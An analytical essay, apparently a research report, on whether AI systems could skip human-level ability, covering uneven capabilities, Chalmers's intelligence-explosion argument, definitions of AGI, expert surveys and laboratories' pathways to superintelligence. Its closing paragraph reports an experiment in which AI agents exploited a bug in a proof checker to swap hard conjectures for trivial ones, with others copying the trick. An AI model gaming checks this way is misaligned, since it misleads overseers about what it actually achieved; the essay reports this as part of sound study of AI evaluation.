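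Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had answered the same questions themselves and knew that an AI had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues couldn't test Fable 5 because Anthropic deliberately limits its abilities in frontier AI research. The same limits may have lowered its score in Epoch AI's test.

### Office work and learning from practice

Tests of the newest models give a fairer picture of AI systems' weaknesses. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, including the two models in the title, which lead its index of general capability. Epoch AI is a research group with skilled staff, so a model could fall short of that standard and still match an average office worker.

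Other weaknesses seem surprising given how well these systems do mathematics. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues noted that language models still hadn't mastered SimpleBench, a set of multiple-choice trick questions, though they had mastered much more technical tests. The researchers link this to the models' tendency not to question the premise of a request.

Some weaknesses have shrunk quickly, including difficulty learning from practice. Kirgis and colleagues report that Opus 4.8 and two other leading models played a complex board game 30 times without improving, even though they could write down what they learned. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Fable 5.2 and two versions of Gemini 4 are the first models to get substantially better over ten games on Epoch AI's board-game test.

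| Ability | Systems tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Claude, with Alpöge | Succeeded where people had failed since 1859 |
| Choosing experiments | Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
| Engineering for a research project | Claude Opus 4.8 | Completed almost without help |
| Improving at a board game | Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models | Improved almost as much as people |
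| Epoch AI's office work | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four others | Below the standard for employees |
| Inventing a training method | GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 | 15% of the human method's gain for Sol, none for Fable 5 |
| Writing a research paper | Claude Opus 4.8 | Original authors rejected both papers |

The table somewhat exaggerates how uneven the abilities are, because its last two rows describe older models than most of the others. If progress is fast, comparing the strengths of November's models with the weaknesses of July's will make any system look lopsided. But the office tasks don't have this problem, and Fable 5.1 failed to check whether results were due to chance in the same experiments that showed how efficient the newest models were.

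### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argues in *The AI Cargo Cult* that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. On this view, the abilities in a table like this could not be added up into one overall score. If intelligence were one dimension, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by it, and nobody can. Squirrels remember where they buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but they are worse than people at many other mental tasks.

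Kelly expects many new kinds of mind, each better than people at some things and worse at others. On this view, there is no single human level that AI could pass or skip. He compares these minds to physical machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a group can outrun and outlift anybody, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical task.

Kelly's objection is strongest against the idea that AI could leap past human level, because that idea needs some measure of a system's overall level. It is weaker against the idea that a system can be better than people at some abilities and worse at others. We can say that a system is at least as good as people at every ability without a formula for combining them, just as a car that is faster, safer and cheaper than another is better however we weigh those qualities. Until a system reaches that point, there may be no fact about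 whether it is above or below human level overall.

Kelly also doubts that any system will match people at everything. He argues that engineering involves trade-offs, so a general-purpose mind can't outperform specialised ones. That argument looks less convincing than it did in 2017. Claude, a general-purpose language model, now helps to prove theorems, writes software and chooses experiments. A specialised chess program may still beat it at chess, but a general system can match people at everything without outperforming every specialised machine.

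### Chalmers's argument without a single measure

Chalmers accepts that there may be no such thing as intelligence in general, and rebuilds the argument for an intelligence explosion using only two specific abilities, *G* and *H*. A system with more *G* can build systems with proportionately more *G*, and *H* is an ability we care about that rises with *G*. For example, *G* might be skill at programming and *H* a particular kind of reasoning.

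In his formal version, *G*(*x*) is how much of the ability a system *x* has, and *G*′(*x*) is the most that any system built by *x* could have. *G* amplifies itself, starting from people, if it meets two conditions:

1. *G*′(people) > *G*(people), so people can build something better than themselves.
2. Whenever *G*(*a*) > *G*(*b*), *G*′(*a*)/*G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*), where *a* and *b* are people or systems in the chain that people start.

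Suppose the best machine that people can build is 10% better than they are. By the second condition, this machine can build a successor at least 10% better than the best that people can build, which is the machine itself. The same reasoning applies to the successor, so after *n* generations *G* has grown by a factor of at least 1.1ⁿ. It would grow a hundredfold within 49 generations.

The connection between *H* and *G* can be much looser, provided that for any level of *H*, some level of *G* guarantees it. A hundredfold increase in *H* would take 73 generations instead of 49 if it required a thousandfold increase in *G*. Chalmers concludes that both abilities will go far beyond human levels unless something stops the process, such as a disaster or a decision not to build the next system.

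He relaxes the argument's requirements in two more ways. *G* and *H* have to rise together only in some type of system that people or their machines could build, not in every possible system. And a system with more *G* doesn't need more *H* itself, as long as it can build other systems that have more *H*. For example, a brilliant machine designer might be no happier than anyone else but still be able to design happy machines.

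This answers Kelly's objection to an intelligence explosion without relying on a single human level of intelligence. *H* could stand for different abilities, and each could pass the human range at a different time. Some might hardly improve for many generations, since a loose connection to *G* means only that they will rise eventually. Others might not rise with *G* at all. Chalmers calls it an open question how many would, and finds it more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. If his argument is right, we should expect abilities to be uneven as AI systems improve.

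### Whether AI research ability amplifies itself

Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate for *G* today. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports two findings by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic's models have improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and most of the current acceleration is probably due to AI itself. Williams adds that the length of software tasks AI completes successfully half the time has doubled every three to four months since 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

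This is evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but Chalmers's second condition is about how good a successor each system could build, not how soon. A company that uses AI might produce the same series of models in half the time, which could make the crossing fast even if *G* didn't amplify itself in his sense. The evidence also comes from companies where people and AI work together, so it doesn't show what AI could build alone.

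Whether AI systems are better researchers than people also depends on how we measure research ability. If it means choosing experiments efficiently, people have already built systems better than themselves, and progress has sped up sharply. If it means the quality of the final answer, TasteVal found no acceleration. If it means inventing methods or carrying a project through to a useful result, the models tested so far are well below good human researchers, and the first condition isn't met.

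Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month doubling time into the AI Futures Model, which forecasts how AI progress might speed up. The model's probability that better choice of experiments alone would set off runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that what they measured on one chip, with quick and clear scores, holds for research on thousands of chips, and that progress won't start to depend on new ideas.

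The most important question is probably how much AI progress depends on new ideas. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier AI development needs open-ended research and how much is steady improvement towards a well-defined goal. If steady improvement is enough, AI may already have most of the skills that *G* requires. If the next large advance needs something like the invention of deep learning, their results and Epoch AI's suggest that people would still have to supply it. Claude's surprising ideas in the Riemann proof are a reason not to be too confident about that. Claude may have done better there because an idea in mathematics can be tested by working through the proof, whereas testing an idea about training requires expensive experiments whose results vary by chance.

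### Three ways to define AGI

Whether AI has reached human level depends on which abilities count. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Under this definition, an ability matters only as much as the paid work that depends on it, so a system could qualify while still being bad at many things that people earn little by doing.

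In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a scale of AGI that covers a wide range of non-physical tasks. They thought ChatGPT already qualified for the lowest level, "emerging" AGI. A "competent" system has to match the median skilled adult at most of the tasks but not all, and it can be far better at some of them without moving to a higher level.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI systems with a well-educated adult on ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and long-term memory, and give up to ten points for each. They count a system as AGI only if it scores 100. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5 scored 57, and neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues consider very long prompts and searches of outside documents to be ways of working around this weakness without fixing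 it.

The cap of ten points limits how much a lopsided system can gain from its strengths. The mathematics score covers subjects up to calculus, so a system that can prove the Riemann hypothesis gets no more than one that can pass a good calculus exam. Great strength in mathematics therefore can't make up for weakness elsewhere, as it could with the geometric mean in the earlier example of five abilities. But adding up the scores can still hide a serious weakness, as Hendrycks and colleagues recognise. A system with full marks for everything except storing memories would score 90, which sounds close to human, but it would be like a colleague with severe amnesia.

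| Definition | What the Riemann proof counts for | What one very weak ability costs | Systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | The economic value of such work | The jobs that depend on that ability | Not yet AGI, if Epoch AI's office tasks are typical |
| Morris's scale | Very high performance on one kind of task | Little, if the system does well at most others | Past the lowest level; "competent" is debatable |
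| Hendrycks's ten scores | No more than a calculus exam | Up to ten points out of 100 | Not yet AGI, unless long-term memory has caught up |

The same systems have been at human level since 2023 on the most generous of these definitions but have not reached it on the strictest. If "emerging" AGI counts as human level, AI has not skipped it, because people have been using such systems for years. If AI has to match people at every ability, it could still skip human level by being far ahead at most abilities by the time it catches up on the last. The first system to qualify will probably be at least as good at mathematics as the systems of 2026, since developers have little reason to give up an ability their systems already have. But mathematics is only one ability, Opus 5.5's lead at choosing experiments is modest, and people are still ahead in much of the other work in these tests.

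## What experts expect and what laboratories say they are building

Several surveys have asked experts how developers will build future AI systems and how long AI will stay near human level. Tests of current systems can't answer these questions. The surveys are more useful as a record of what experts believed than as a guide to which route will succeed.

### Which route experts favoured

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports the results of a questionnaire sent to 549 people in 2012 and 2013. The 170 who replied came from four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two Oxford conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. The questions were about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person.

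In one question, respondents chose the research approaches they thought might contribute most to such AI. They could choose as many as they liked, and chose nearly five on average.

| Approach | Share who chose it | Part it plays in the leading systems of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% | Mostly indirect |
| Algorithms from computational neuroscience | 42.0% | Small |
| Artificial neural networks | 39.6% | Central |
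| Faster hardware | 37.3% | Central |
| Large datasets | 35.5% | Central |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% | None |
| Evolutionary methods | 29.0% | Small, as in AlphaEvolve |

Today's language models combine neural networks, fast hardware and large datasets, yet fewer than 40% of respondents chose any one of these. AlexNet had won the ImageNet contest just weeks before the first questionnaires went out, so few people can have realised how much it would matter. About a third chose a method that was still completely unknown, which was sensible because the transformer was more than four years away.

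In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 46% of the respondents from the AGI conferences favoured emulation, but none of the 29 most-cited researchers who replied did. That sample is small, but if one in ten of the most-cited researchers favoured emulation, the chance of finding no supporters among 29 would be less than 5%. The AGI conferences took place in Oxford, where Sandberg and Bostrom had written their roadmap for emulation, and conference participants made up about two-thirds of emulation's supporters in the survey.

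Müller and Bostrom attached little importance to the list of approaches, which they called "an eclectic mix". They included it partly to make respondents think about what the task involves before giving a date. They found no relevant link between the approaches respondents chose and how soon those respondents expected high-level machine intelligence.

By 2025 experts clearly favoured machine learning over brain emulation, at least as the source of the first conscious machine. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people who work on AI, philosophy, forecasting and related subjects which kind of "digital mind" (a computer system capable of subjective experience) would come first. The median probabilities were 50% for machine learning, 15% for a brain simulation and 10% for anything else, such as neuromorphic hardware. The median probability that nobody will ever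 create a digital mind was 20%.

The same people thought a brain simulation was the system most likely to be capable of consciousness in principle, at 88% compared with 70% for machine learning. They expected it to arrive late because nobody can yet scan a brain in enough detail, the Human Brain Project fell short of its goals, and investors now prefer AI they can sell. Some thought AI might eventually speed up work on emulation, in which case emulation could arrive after AGI.

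The 15% probably overstates the chance these experts gave emulation of producing the first human-level AI. Someone who doubts that language models can ever be conscious might expect them to reach AGI but still name a brain simulation as the first digital mind. Of the respondents, 89% thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before AGI.

### How soon superintelligence would follow

Müller and Bostrom also told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point. They then asked how likely it was that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of its arrival, and within 30 years.

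| Group | Replies | Median for 2 years | Median for 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| Most-cited researchers | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

The AGI conferences supplied 42% of the replies. Without them, the overall median for 30 years would have been between 50% and 60%.

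The two-year figure also puts an upper limit on the probability the median respondent could have given to a leap past human level. A system that made such a leap would do most jobs at least as well as a typical person, so it would count as high-level machine intelligence and as superintelligence on the same day. Anyone who answered consistently must have included a leap in the two-year figure, along with any slower crossing that took less than two years. The median respondent therefore gave the two together only a 10% chance. The answers are much weaker evidence about uneven abilities, because a system could be hopeless at a minority of professions and still meet both definitions.

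AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers a similar question in 2022, about AI that is vastly better than people at all professions. Their median estimate was a 60% chance that it would arrive within 30 years of human-level AI, close to what the technical researchers had answered a decade earlier.

### What the surveys can and can't show

Small changes in a question can greatly change experts' forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, discusses a large survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers checked and revised it. The median date in the survey was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some difference makes sense, because employers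 also have to adopt the machines. According to Sarma and colleagues, however, the framing of a question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

The 2047 estimate was also 13 years earlier than the one from a survey a year before. Forecasts from prediction markets and from models based on computing power have moved earlier too, and now put AGI in the 2030s. Sarma and colleagues think the earlier dates are more credible because the different methods agree. But the methods may be less independent than they look, since the people behind all of them were watching the same language models improve.

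The main difficulty is that nobody can yet check these forecasts against the arrival of AGI. Müller and Bostrom collected some older polls whose answers can be partly checked:

- In about 1972 Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show adult human intelligence. The largest group said it would take more than 50 years, but a sizeable minority expected it within about 20.
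- At a Dartmouth conference in 2006, about four in five of those who voted thought machines would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it.
- At an AGI conference in 2009, 21 people estimated when AI would have an even chance of reaching three milestones. They put a school exam for nine-year-olds at 2030, the Turing test (passing for a person in conversation) at 2040, and research worthy of a Nobel Prize at 2045.

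The 2009 answers are the most interesting on whether AI could skip the human level, because the forecasters expected it to develop roughly as a person does, from schoolchild to adult to great scientist. Language models instead passed much harder exams well before 2030, and Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis while the best models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for office work. The forecasters expected abilities to arrive later than they did, and in a much more human order.

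Even a mathematical model of AI progress depends on judgement. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), the time from AGI to superintelligence depends on how strongly AI progress feeds on itself. The model measures this feedback with a number like the reproduction number of an epidemic, and improvement becomes self-sustaining when the number is above 1. The transition takes 72 years with no feedback, about 53 with weak feedback, and less than half a year with very strong feedback. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, because the modeller chooses the strength of the feedback. The model also assumes that ability rises continuously, from 0.5 at AGI to 0.8 at superintelligence, so it can produce a fast transition but not one that skips the levels in between.

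### Safe Superintelligence's "straight shot"

Safe Superintelligence describes its plan in terms that sound like skipping human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-creator of AlexNet and later OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, it calls itself the world's first "straight-shot" laboratory of its kind, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It says its business model protects the work from short-term commercial pressure. It promises scientific breakthroughs but names no technical method, and it doesn't say that its research will avoid human-level systems.

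The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？* (2026) that the company had raised $7 billion before July 2026, when it announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia that should increase its computing power tenfold within a year. News organisations put Nvidia's investment at $5 billion. The company had no revenue and no plans to sell AI products soon, and 33 people listed it as their employer on LinkedIn.

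In August 2026 Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that Safe Superintelligence's first product might be close, though the evidence was thin. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) traces the speculation to Martin Casado, a partner at one of the company's investors, who said he had been given access to the year's most important new model but didn't name its maker. Earlier that month, another investor had said the company planned to release its first model in August.

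In interviews, Sutskever has said that today's models generalise far worse than people do, and that the field has to return to basic research because adding data and computing power no longer brings the same kind of progress. 余 (2026), in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元*, reports that he favours a learning mechanism similar to the brain's. That would make his company's project partly brain-inspired, though nothing suggests that the company is copying a brain. A new learning method might also bring a sudden advance, as Byrnes expects, but a company could sell every version it built while it developed such a method.

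On the public evidence, "straight shot" describes a choice about what to sell rather than a technical route around human-level AI. When the Nvidia deal was announced, Sutskever said the company had research worth scaling up. Scaling up a method normally means testing it in small systems and then building larger ones, and some of those systems could be at about human level even if no customer ever uses them.

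Sutskever has also qualified the commercial promise, saying in November 2025 that even a straight shot would involve "a gradual release", according to Marketing AI Institute. In the same interview, he compared his intended system to an extremely bright fifteen-year-old who knows little at first but can learn any job. Such a system would be superhuman at learning but initially less skilled than an experienced worker at most jobs. People might see it reach and then exceed human skill one job at a time.

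Even if the company kept everything secret until the end, people could still use human-level AI if other companies were selling it by then.

### Google DeepMind's four pathways

In *From AGI to ASI*, Google DeepMind researchers Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) place AGI before superintelligence. They define AGI as AI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks, and ask what could happen after that. Their paper is an analysis rather than a company plan, and they don't argue that AGI must come first. They expect AI's abilities to be uneven, and write that the first AGI "will already be superhuman on many tasks", since current models are already superhuman in many respects.

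Their standard for superintelligence requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and to do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system as good as an individual expert at everything would fall between AGI and superintelligence. AI could therefore surpass the best individual person and still be far from superintelligence.

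The first pathway is to scale up existing methods. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware provides 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. At that rate, it would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years, though ability might rise much more slowly. A leap would be most surprising on this pathway because it is the one where forecasters can best extrapolate from past results.

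A new paradigm, such as a completely different architecture or way of training, is much harder to predict because nobody has past results from it to extrapolate. This pathway therefore leaves the most room for a leap, and it is the closest to what Sutskever describes. The new paradigm might come from brain science, since the paper's examples include networks that communicate in pulses as neurons do.

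Superintelligence could also emerge from an enormous number of AGIs working together, as a company or a research institute can solve problems that none of its members could solve alone. No single system would have to exceed human level, but this route would require human-level AI rather than skip it.

The last pathway is recursive self-improvement. Genewein and colleagues divide it into three processes that resemble the ways human abilities grew. AI can improve its own code and chips, much as evolution changed our genes. It can produce proofs, tools and training data that later systems learn from, as people learn from books. AI systems can also specialise, and use the resources this saves to create more systems and specialise further.

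Research tends to get harder as a field matures. Keeping up the historical rate of progress in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many more people takes decades. But if the number of AI systems a company could run as researchers for the same money grew tenfold a year, it would be 18 times as large after about 15 months. These systems would still have to wait for experiments and for factories to make new chips.

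Evaluation may be a more serious obstacle. To improve a system that is already better than people, developers need to know which of its answers are best, and human judges may no longer be able to tell. Automatic tests can fail too. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others copied the trick, though some objected and tried to alert the organisers. Self-improvement may therefore favour the abilities that are easiest to test, which would make an uneven range of abilities more likely.
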